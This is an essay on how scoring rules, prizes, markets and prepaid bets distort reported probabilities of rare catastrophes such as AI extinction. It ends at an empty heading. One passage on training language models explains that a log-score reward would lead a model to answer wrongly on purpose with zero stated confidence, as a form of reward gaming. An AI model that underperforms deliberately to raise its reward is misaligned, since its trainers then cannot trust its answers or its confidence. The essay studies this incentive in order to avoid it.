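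Some forecasters set their own limits on the probabilities they report. Metaculus runs tournaments for bots that use language models to research questions and enter forecasts. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) covers 39 developers who responded after the Fall 2025 tournament, 29 of them prize winners. Of the winners, 38% kept their bots' forecasts between a minimum and a maximum. The share was 47% among the top 15 winners and 29% among the rest. The correlation between using such limits and scoring well was 0.48.

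The next tournament did not repeat this result. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which covers Spring 2026, found a correlation of −0.03 among 41 bots. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Fall figure covers only winners and the Spring figure covers all bots with at least 100 scored forecasts. The Fall correlation may also have arisen by chance. The Spring survey tested 33 features, and so many comparisons on so few bots will produce some sizeable correlations by chance.

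There is still good reason to limit a bot's forecasts, because a bot sometimes misreads a question. Suppose a bot gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 1,000 events. It reads 990 of the questions correctly, and one of those events happens, about as many as forecast. It misreads the other ten, and five of those events happen. Six of the 1,000 events have then happened, so 0.6% would have been the best single probability to report for all of them. A minimum of 0.6% would have raised the bot's total log score by 5.8 points.

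With that minimum, the forecasts are right on average, but 990 of them are six times too high. The developer accepts this because she can't tell in advance which ten the bot will misread. Someone who wants to know whether the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.01% gets 0.6% in either case, which mainly reflects how often the bot makes mistakes.

The wording of a prompt may have a similar effect. Metaculus gives its own bots the same instructions for every yes-or-no question, which end by asking for "Probability: ZZ%", from 0 to 100. A model can still answer 0.1%, but the two-letter placeholder suggests a whole percentage. Developers who care about small probabilities should ask for decimals and keep the model's original answer alongside the limited one.

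### Rewards for training language models

Researchers also use scoring rules to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. An infinite penalty would make this unworkable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious problem with the log score, which arises when the same model chooses an answer and states how confident it is.

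They give the model one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states that chance honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

A better answer always earns more. If they used the log score instead, the expected reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer with an even chance of being right would then score −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score zero. The model would therefore do better to answer wrongly on purpose unless it could find an answer with at least a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues proved that any bounded proper rule avoids this problem if the point for correctness carries enough weight.

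Their method worked well on ordinary questions. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, down from 0.37 under training that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. But they measured the gap by sorting answers into ten bins, the lowest of which covers 0% to 10%, so a model could do well on that test without distinguishing 0.1% from 1%.

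Brier rewards have since become common in this kind of work. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tests a new method against a Brier reward, which it treats as the established method. Ye and colleagues used Brier rewards to train a model to forecast 1,028 real events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model could search the news as it stood on several dates before each outcome was known. On later events, its Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626.

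A bounded reward of this kind gives a model very little training on extreme probabilities. If a model reported 1% instead of a correct 0.1% on all 1,028 events, it would lose an expected 0.08 points in total on the ordinary Brier score. It would lose as much by being 29 percentage points off on a single question. Training will correct the large error long before the small ones.

Another common training step can push small probabilities down even when the reward is proper. The program compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward. In many versions it also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so that every question has a similar influence on training. Ye and colleagues proved that this division changes the probability the model learns to report, unless the rewards vary equally under every outcome.

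If a model's answers about a rare event are scattered closely around 0.1%, their Brier rewards vary about 1,000 times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes that difference, so the rare outcome loses most of its influence. According to Ye and colleagues' formula, training would then steer a model with a correct belief of 0.1% towards an answer of about one in a million, and lower still as its answers fell. A model with a belief of 30% would initially move towards 16%. Their experiments confirmed that the division made probability forecasts worse while hardly affecting how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right. The researchers left the division out, and anyone who trains a model to estimate catastrophic risks should do the same.

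The choice of rewards is wider than a Brier score or a log score with a limit. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score AI agents on how well they predict their own success. For the log score they use a report floor of 0.000001, a thousand times lower than Metaculus'. They also describe a family of strictly proper rules with two adjustable parameters. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, and the log score is the limit as both approach zero. With both at one half, the loss if the event happens is

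arccos(√p) − √(p(1 − p)),

and the loss if it does not is the same expression with 1 − p in place of p. The worst loss is about 1.57, and honesty is the only best report for every belief, with no floor or cap. If an organiser staked $100 on this rule, our forecaster would lose about 3 cents on average by reporting 1%, compared with 0.8 cents under the Brier score and 10 cents under the log score with Metaculus' limits.

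The log score is therefore still better for probabilities above its floor, but the intermediate rule is better below it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.01% has to report 0.1% on Metaculus. Under the intermediate rule she can report 0.01%, and she would lose by reporting 0.1% instead, though only a tenth of a cent.

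## Paying prizes in a forecasting tournament

Most tournament organisers rank forecasters and give money or a title to those at the top, rather than paying each forecaster according to her score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, mention two practical reasons: a single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments, and it costs less to administer. But a forecaster who wants a prize cares about her chance of finishing first, and the report with the best expected score may not give her the best chance.

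### Four forecasters and one prize

Suppose four forecasters each believe that an event has a 5% chance. The one with the best score wins the whole prize, and a random draw breaks any tie. If all four report 5%, each has a 25% chance of winning. If one of them reports 1% instead, she has the best score whenever the event doesn't happen, so she has a 95% chance of winning. The three honest forecasters have a 1.7% chance each. Her false report worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0016, but the prize depends only on who ranks first.

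The others can work this out too. Anyone who expects a rival to report 1% does better by going lower, and the undercutting stops only when all four report zero. Each then has a 25% chance of winning again. If she went back to reporting 5%, her chance of winning would fall to 5%, because she would win only if the event happened. The organiser therefore receives a forecast of 0%, even though none of the forecasters believes it.

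In a larger crowd, some people do better by betting on the unlikely outcome. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied contests among forecasters who share a belief. They proved that in a large enough contest, when nobody can gain by changing only their own report, everyone reports either 0% or 100%, in proportions close to the true probabilities. For an event with a 5% chance, 40 forecasters are enough, with 38 reporting 0% and two reporting 100%. The average report is exactly 5%, although the median is zero. If the forecasters all believe the chance is 0.1%, the same pattern takes 2,000 of them. In a contest of 100 people with that belief, nobody gains by reporting more than 0% if everyone else reports 0%.

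The problem remains when forecasters hold different beliefs. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a 50% chance on which Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is exactly right but cannot win, because either Bob or Charlie will be closer to the outcome. Our forecaster is in the same position if she reports 0.1% and her rivals report 0.01% and 1%.

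Some contestants exploit this. As Witkowski and colleagues recount, Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He later explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A prize can distort reports even if forecasters aren't ranked. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper. A weather forecaster's bonus should therefore be proportional to her score, instead of starting once the score passes a threshold. A prize that cannot fall below zero is also nonlinear, because further losses don't reduce it once it reaches zero. This floor works like a loss cap, except that a forecaster's results on other questions determine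 when it takes effect.

### When the best forecaster loses

First place can be weak evidence of skill even if everyone is honest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

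The best contestants all make nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and in a large field a few of them get lucky. On 100 tosses of a fair coin, someone who always reports 50% has a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who randomly reports 40% or 60% has an expected score of 26, but has about a 15% chance of scoring below 25. In a field with a hundred such people, at least one will almost certainly score below 25.

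When Aldous gave even the best contestants errors of 15 points, the more accurate ones won more often, though still less often than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves less room for lucky outliers. The superforecasters stayed accurate for several years after their selection, so real tournaments find some skill.

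A lucky contestant in Aldous's simulations could have erred in either direction, but in a tournament about events with a 0.1% chance, whoever reported the lowest probabilities usually wins.

### Why more questions usually help

The score lost by distorting answers grows in proportion to the number of independent questions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulates a forecaster who knows the true distributions and competes with 30 others on five questions about quantities. If she is honest, she finishes in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one answer raises this to 16.2%, and distorting two raises it to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single answer helps her much less.

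MacKay calculates how many questions it takes for skill to show when the questions are evenly balanced. A forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. The table compares this with two tournaments about events that each have a 0.1% chance of happening. In both, one forecaster always reports 0.1% and the other always reports zero. The events are independent in the first tournament but share a cause in the second, where there is a 1% chance that a dangerous kind of AI exists. If it exists, each event has a 10% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, none can happen.

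| Questions | Balanced events: forecaster 10 points off wins | Rare, independent events: forecaster reporting zero wins | Rare events with a shared cause: forecaster reporting zero wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 90% | 99% |
| 400 | 2% | 67% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 37% | 99% |

Extra questions add little when their answers depend on a shared cause. If the dangerous kind of AI doesn't exist, all the questions resolve "no", so a thousand of them test little more than whether it exists. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes the limiting case, in which perfectly correlated events reveal no more about who is skilled than a single event does. For weaker correlations, the paper proves a guarantee for a contest design where the required number of questions grows with the square of the number of events in each closely linked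 group. Questions about AI catastrophe by 2030, 2040 and 2050, or in different countries, are likely to form one such group.

Using independent questions does not fully solve the problem either, because a forecaster who is far ahead may want to protect her lead. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, studied a contest in which one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the rest report 50% on everything. Suppose she knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way. If she reports 90%, she beats the others when more than 70% of the events go that way. If she reports 70%, she beats them when more than 60% do. With 32 events, reporting 70% cuts her chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. Few people would hedge for such a small gain, but those who did would submit forecasts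 20 percentage points from their beliefs, and the incentive to hedge remains however many events there are.

MacKay did something similar when he was leading his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament with a few matches left. He switched to more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, and these were almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting all along. He advises collecting every forecast before the first result. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard. They also found that two rivals of similar skill, each unsure what the other will report, should report nearly honest forecasts.

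### Metaculus' squared scores

Since March 2024, Metaculus has based prizes on the square of each forecaster's summed Peer scores. Before that, a forecaster's share of the money rose with the exponential of a summed log-based score. An exponential undoes a logarithm, so the reward on each question depended roughly on the probability she had given to what happened, divided by the median forecaster's. This is close to the improper rule in the die example, under which the best report was zero. Adding questions didn't fix this, because the rewards multiplied together and exaggerating on each question gave the highest expected product.

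Squaring is much safer. Suppose our forecaster has A points from other questions, and everyone else also reports 0.1% on this one. If she scores x points on it, her prize is proportional to

(A + x)² = A² + 2Ax + x².

The middle term rewards honesty, because x comes from a proper score. The last term rewards any large score, positive or negative. If the sum of all contestants' squares stays about the same, honesty is her best choice when A is above 100. She can earn 100 points on one question by giving the actual outcome 2.7 times as much probability as the others do, so a strong forecaster in a long tournament should have well over 100. If she could still enjoy the money after a catastrophe, her best report is 0.35% with 50 points and 1.6% with 20 points.

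The rule that negative sums earn nothing has the opposite effect. Suppose she and everyone else believe the probability of a catastrophe is 1%, and she has 150 points. If she reports 0.1% and a catastrophe happens, she will lose 230 points, but her prize can't fall below zero. Her expected prize is 0.2% larger than if she had honestly reported 1%.

These calculations support Metaculus' claim that the rule is effectively proper for strong forecasters in an ordinary tournament with many independent questions. The remaining problem affects people with totals near zero. Metaculus describes it as an edge case that they can ignore, but in a tournament made up of catastrophe questions, most totals would stay near zero. If our forecaster reports 0.1% and the others 1%, each "no" earns her 0.9 points, so she needs 111 of them to reach 100. Metaculus also gives less weight to highly correlated questions,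 which is sensible but would make these totals even smaller. An organiser who wants to keep this rule should put a few catastrophe questions into a large tournament on other subjects, so that forecasters can earn most of their points from the other questions.

### The flaw on Good Judgment Open

The way a scoring rule treats time can also make it improper. Sempere and Lawsen found such a flaw on Good Judgment Open and other sites that used the same software. These sites averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the period until the question resolved. If a question planned for a year resolved after two weeks, those two weeks counted as much as a whole year would have.

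Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. An early forecast counts in full if the event happens but makes up only 2/52 of the average if it doesn't. The best report for the first two weeks is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%.

Suppose the same rule applies to our forecaster, her question stays open for four years, and a catastrophe is equally likely on any day. Her best report on the first day is then about 0.8%, nearly eight times her belief. The sites accepted only whole percentages, so she would enter 1%.

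Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during the forecasting programme that first identified the superforecasters, but the other participants voted against a correction. Its in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. A simple remedy, which Metaculus uses, is to divide the score by the question's planned length even if the question resolves early.

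Rankings and prizes also affect which questions people answer and what they share. If a site ranks people by their average Brier score, they do best to avoid uncertain questions. Catastrophe questions can easily improve such an average. Someone with an average of 0.15 on 100 ordinary questions can improve it to 0.125 by reporting 0.1% on 20 catastrophes that don't happen. Scoring people relative to other forecasters removes most of this advantage. Prizes also discourage people from explaining their forecasts, since rivals can use the information. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster said they had come to comment less for this reason, especially in tournaments with money at stake.

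### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty the only best choice if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. For any set of outcomes there are infinitely many possible reports but only a few possible winners, so some false reports must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one question, each wins with probability

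1/n + (1/n) × (R − R̄),

where R is her own score and R̄ is the average score of the others. The scores must come from a strictly proper rule with values between 0 and 1, where higher is better, such as one minus the Brier score. She can't influence R̄, so her chance of winning is highest when her expected score is highest. As with payment in lottery tickets, her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

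In the example with four forecasters, the one who reports 1% instead of her honest 5% now has a 25.06% chance of winning if the event doesn't happen and a 23.06% chance if it does. Her overall chance is 24.96%, slightly less than the 25% she would have if she reported 5%. When the forecaster with the top score wins the prize, the same false report gives her a 95% chance.

This scheme encourages honest forecasts, but the incentive is very weak. With 100 forecasters and a $10,000 prize, each has about $100 at stake, so reporting 1% instead of 0.1% costs our forecaster 0.8 cents on average, the same as when she was paid $100 by Brier score. Even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning.

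For a tournament with several questions, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances of winning across all of them. Honest reporting is then still the best strategy no matter how closely the events are linked, which makes this version suitable for questions about AI catastrophe. But with 100 questions, a false report on one of them lowers the forecaster's chance of winning by only a hundredth as much as it would in a single-question tournament. The organiser can instead hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but both this result and the proof that honest reporting is the best strategy require independent events.

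The second version also needs a large number of questions. Frongillo and colleagues showed in 2021 that this number grows roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. In a field with one perfect forecaster and 99 hopeless ones, the perfect one has only a 2% chance of winning each lottery and each of the others has slightly less than 1%, so one of the 99 can easily stay ahead for a long time by luck.

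### Newer designs

The same 2021 paper offers a compromise in which forecaster i wins with probability proportional to exp(η × Sᵢ), where Sᵢ is her total score and η is a small positive number. Large differences in total score matter much more than in the other lotteries, and the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of n. Honest reporting is no longer exactly optimal, but Frongillo and colleagues proved a limit on how far a sensible report can be from the forecaster's belief.

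That limit is in percentage points, which makes it much less useful near zero. With 100 forecasters and about 17,000 questions, the formula guarantees reports within 10 points of belief and a 95% chance of picking a winner close to the best. Lowering the limit to 0.1 points raises the number of questions the guarantee requires to about 1.7 million, and a forecaster who believes 0.1% could still report zero. Actual distortions may be far smaller than this worst case, but nobody has measured them.

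*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no meaningful competition is known to have used either kind of lottery, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. It proposes scoring each forecaster against her most accurate peers instead of against the outcomes. For every question, a program finds the roughly 5% of other forecasters who did best on the remaining questions, averages their forecasts, and scores her by her distance from that average. Someone who reported 6% for an event with a true chance of 5% then does well even if the event happens.

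Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two past tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and one with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, the new scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than ordinary Brier scores did. Old data can't show whether people would report more honestly under the new scores, and the researchers have no direct proof that they would. In a tournament consisting only of catastrophe questions that all resolve "no", the most accurate peers would be those who reported the lowest probabilities, and everyone else would do best to copy them. An organiser could reduce this problem by choosing the peers for their accuracy on ordinary questions.

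## Paying for forecasts of events that few would survive

A prize motivates a forecaster only if she expects to be able to spend it. After an AI catastrophe, she might be dead, the organiser might be bankrupt, or there might be little left to buy. Let v be the value to her of a dollar paid after a catastrophe, as a fraction of the value of a dollar paid without one. If v is 0.1, a $100 prize after a catastrophe is worth as much to her as a $10 prize without one.

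### The best report when survival is uncertain

Suppose a proper scoring rule gives a forecaster S₁(p) if the event happens and S₀(p) if it doesn't. She chooses her report p to maximise

q × v × S₁(p) + (1 − q) × S₀(p).

The two weights, qv and 1 − q, no longer add up to 1. Dividing both by their sum leaves the best report unchanged and turns them into probabilities. She therefore faces the same choice as someone whose rewards always keep their full value and whose belief is

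qv / (1 − q + qv).

Because the rule is proper, that person would report her belief, so this number is our forecaster's best report too.

| Belief | Best report if v = 0.5 | Best report if v = 0.1 | Best report if v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 0% |

The derivation holds for any proper scoring rule, so switching from the Brier score to the log score does not solve the problem. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, but this does not deter someone who thinks no one would survive the event to see the penalty. Reputational rewards have the same problem as money, since a title such as "superforecaster" is worth little when no one is left to recognise it.

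The value of v depends on the chances of survival and on what money would be worth afterwards. Suppose our forecaster thinks that half of the possible AI catastrophes would kill everyone. In the other half, she expects a 60% chance that both she and the organiser survive, and thinks money would then be worth half as much as now. Her v is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, and her best report is 0.015%. The XPT defined AI extinction as leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors, out of more than 8 billion people. An average person's chance of being among them is less than one in 1.6 million, so v for that event is practically zero.

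The formula shrinks reports of all small probabilities by the same factor, but the temptation to follow it is much stronger for forecasters who think the risk is high. Suppose $100 depends on the Brier score and v is zero. If humanity survives, honest reports of 0.1%, 10% and 50% cost the forecaster a hundredth of a cent, $1 and $25 respectively. A panel paid this way is therefore more likely to lose its high estimates than to have its low ones fall further.

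If an organiser knew v, she could multiply any payment after a catastrophe by 1/v, paying ten times as much when v is 0.1, though no multiple is large enough when v is zero. But v differs between forecasters, and a promise of extra money after a global disaster isn't very credible.

### When choices cannot reveal beliefs

Economists call this problem state-dependent utility: how much a person values money depends on what happens in the world. It undermines the classic method of inferring people's beliefs from the bets they accept. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) explains the problem with an example that the game theorist Robert Aumann sketched in letters to the statistician Leonard Savage. Mr Smith bets on whether his wife will survive an operation, and he privately thinks her chances are even.

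If he would enjoy money only half as much after her death (v = 0.5), he bets like a man who gives her a one-third chance of dying. If nothing would matter to him any more (v = 0), he bets like a man who thinks she can't die. In both cases his bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions for consistent choice, so an observer can't tell from them that anything is wrong.

The same difficulty applies to our forecaster's number. A report of 0.1% could come from someone who believes 0.1% and would value the reward fully after a catastrophe, from someone who believes 1% and has a v of about 0.1, or from someone who believes 50% and has a v of 0.001. According to Baccelli, the only safe conclusion from someone's willingness to bet on an event is that she doesn't consider it impossible. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, traces the problem to a tacit convention, not implied by Savage's conditions,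 that money has the same value in every state of the world. Karni and Safra titled a 1995 article *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*.

Kadane and Winkler examined the practical consequences for three ways of eliciting probabilities (lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes) in a 1988 article, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. If a person has no other stake in the event, payment in lottery tickets reveals her probability whatever her attitude to risk, and scoring rules and promissory notes come close when the payments are small. If she does have other stakes, and an extra dollar is worth less to her the richer she is, all three methods can give the wrong probability.

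Everyone has a stake in whether an AI catastrophe happens. Paying in lottery tickets doesn't remove the resulting distortion, because a winning ticket is also worth only v times as much after a catastrophe. Keeping payments small doesn't remove it either. The distortion can also push forecasts upwards. Suppose our forecaster expects to survive a catastrophe but lose nine-tenths of her wealth, and her satisfaction from money grows with its logarithm. A small payment would then be worth ten times as much to her after the catastrophe as without it, and her best report would be about 1% instead of 0.1%.

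One of several proposed remedies is to measure only the product of belief and value, which is enough to predict what people will do but is no use to someone who wants a forecast. Savage himself proposed treating "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" as two different outcomes. Baccelli objects that this would require people to compare impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails.

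Baccelli favours questions about hypothetical probabilities, an approach that *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) helped to develop. An interviewer could ask our forecaster to imagine that the chance of a catastrophe is 50%, and to choose between $100 paid only after a catastrophe and $10 paid only if there isn't one. If she finds the two equally attractive, her v is 0.1. The interviewer can then work out that a report of 0.01% in the real exercise reflects a belief of 0.1%.

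Nobody can observe such a choice, because the forecaster can't adopt a different belief in order to make it. The interviewer has to trust what she says she would choose, so it may be simpler to ask for her probability and trust that instead. The method can still distinguish a person who thinks extinction is impossible from one who wouldn't care about money afterwards, but it can't find the second person's probability.

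Other procedures need less trust. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) offers two kinds of procedure for people whose other stakes are hidden. One relies on the idea that utility may have an upper limit, and the other infers a person's stakes from her earlier choices. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) describes an experimental design for people whose preferences depend on the state of the world but who otherwise maximise expected utility. These ideas might work for a catastrophe that most people would survive. Any procedure that relies on payments after the event fails for extinction, because a reward of $1 million is then no more attractive than no reward.

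An organiser who wants forecasts of extinction should therefore pay a flat fee for taking part, or reward something she can check in time, such as how well forecasters predict another group's median forecast or the early warning signs of a catastrophe. A flat fee gives people no reason to think harder, but it doesn't reward them for reporting zero. The experiments on lottery payments also suggest that many people answer honestly by default.

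### Shares in extinction

The same problem is easier to see in a prediction market. Suppose a "yes" share pays $1 if AI causes human extinction before a deadline, and a "no" share pays $1 otherwise. Even someone who is sure that extinction is coming has no reason to pay anything for a "yes" share she plans to hold until the market resolves, because no one would be alive to spend the payout.

The price of "no" shares says little about beliefs either. Consider a trader who would otherwise keep her money in savings until the deadline. If humanity dies out, both the savings and the share are worthless, so she only needs to compare them in the case where it survives. At a real interest rate of r and with T years to go, she'll pay up to

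1 / (1 + r)^T

dollars for a "no" share, whatever probability she gives to extinction. At the 4% used earlier to show the cost of forgone interest, she won't bet against "yes" below about 15 cents if the deadline is four years away. If the deadline is 2100, she'll pay only 5.5 cents for "no", and "yes" could trade at 94 cents without attracting her to the other side. (This again assumes that the market pays no interest.)

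So traders who care only about money have no reason to buy "yes" at any price, and no reason to bet against it until the price is well above zero. The price could be anywhere between zero and that level. Some people may buy "yes" to make a point. Others may buy it at 5 cents in the hope of selling it at 8 when public alarm grows, but their profit depends on what other traders will think next year. The last person to hold the share gets nothing, and traders who expect this have less reason to buy it earlier.

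Play-money markets avoid some of these difficulties because their users trade for enjoyment and status. The site Manifold has also offered interest-free loans on bets, which reduces the effect of distant deadlines. A copy of its page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, stored in September 2024, lists prices for related questions, including a 7% chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. A similar question, which the site would cancel in 2027, stood at 12%.

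The wording of the two questions may explain part of the gap. But if cancellation undoes the trades, nobody can profit from being right about 2028 or 2029 in the second market, so its price is closer to the result of an opinion poll. Even in the market priced at 7%, only traders who bet against extinction could ever enjoy their winnings. Both figures are many times higher than the superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100 in the XPT, although the markets' deadline is 70 years earlier. These high prices are weak evidence about extinction, but fairly good evidence that traders have little incentive to push such prices down.

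### Paying the pessimist first

Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still bet if one of them is paid before the outcome is known. The economist Bryan Caplan describes this as "The optimist prepays the pessimist." The pessimist can spend the money before the extinction she expects, and she repays a larger amount if the world survives.

Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI. Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if non-aligned AI (roughly, AI outside human control) has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans still live on the Earth's surface. Caplan would therefore win even if an AI catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, so the bet doesn't cover most of the outcomes in our forecaster's question.

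To find the belief that such a bet implies, suppose the pessimist receives X now and must repay Y in T years if the world survives. Let r be the real interest rate at which she would be willing to postpone spending if she were certain to survive. The expected repayment is then worth (1 − q) × Y / (1 + r)^T to her today. She gains from the bet if that is less than X, which means that

q > 1 − X(1 + r)^T / Y.

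At an interest rate of zero, doubling the money implies a belief of at least 50%. This threshold falls as the interest rate rises, and over 13 years it falls quickly.

The table also covers a second bet, which Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, published in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 21 April 2030.

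| Real interest rate | Lowest belief at which Yudkowsky gains (13 years) | Lowest belief at which Colbourn gains (3.7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 39% |
| 10% | 0% | 29% |
| 20% | 0% | 2% |

In their bets with Caplan, Yudkowsky in effect borrowed at 5.5% a year above inflation, and Colbourn at about 21%. Colbourn's 2026 bet is therefore much better evidence of a high estimate of the risk. Caplan also regards it as a far better deal for himself, though he notes that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

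Neither bet cleanly measures belief. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's 2017 post, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at 3% above inflation, he would have owed about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing after extinction in either case. The loan would have been better for him whatever he believed. Accepting the bet reveals a belief only if the pessimist can't borrow more cheaply or gets something else from the bet.

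The optimist's side of the bet has a similar weakness. If Caplan would otherwise have saved his $100, extinction would have destroyed those savings too, so he gains from the bet as long as real interest rates stay below 5.5%. He described it as mainly a bet on interest rates and said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

Yudkowsky joked that he made the bet to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. Caplan kept winning his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Yudkowsky also warned readers that the bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a firm view about the probability, so it would be a mistake to quote it as "Yudkowsky puts extinction by 2030 at 35%".

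Publicity can also make a bet worth taking when a loan would cost less. Colbourn had agreed to a larger bet in 2024, in which the other party gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. He promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any heir is alive at the end of 2027. He said he wanted to show he meant what he said, and thought the money would do more good for PauseAI in 2024 than later. At the time he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%. At 10% above inflation, a loan of $250 on the dates of his bet with Caplan would cost him $356 in 2030, which is $144 less than the bet, a modest amount to pay for attention to a cause.

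Default is another difficulty, because a pessimist who is confident of extinction has little reason to keep money for repayment. The donor in the 2024 bet expected shares to return 5% a year above inflation, so he needed at least a 60% chance of getting paid. The risk of default also changes what a bet implies about the pessimist's beliefs. Suppose Colbourn discounts at 2% and thinks there is a 20% chance that he'll never have to repay Caplan even if the world survives. His bet then makes sense if he thinks the chance of the world ending is at least 33%, instead of 46%. The two parties could agree to set the repayment aside in advance, but a pessimist who has to set aside $500 to receive $250 has less to spend before the end.

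Prepaid bets are almost useless for measuring small probabilities. Suppose an optimist offers our forecaster $100 now, and she discounts at 2% a year. If the deadline is four years away, she should be willing to repay up to $108.35 if she thinks the probability is 0.1%, and up to $109.34 if she thinks it is 1%. The difference of 99 cents equals about 0.23 percentage points of interest a year. Nobody knows her own discount rate that precisely, and a slight doubt about repayment would matter more. Such bets can distinguish a belief of 50% from one of 1%, but not 1% from 0.1%.

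A large bet made in August 2026 avoids prepayment because it is on economic growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others will win $240,000 if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Otherwise, they will pay $60,000 to the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. At those odds, MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

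This threshold also depends on v, because money may be worth less in a much richer world. If winnings after explosive growth are worth half as much, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. MacAskill's share would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Money might be worth more than usual there at that time, so his threshold could be below 20%. The parties rely on their reputations instead of a locked deposit, which is more reasonable here because whoever pays after an economic boom should be able to afford it.

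### What interest rates can reveal

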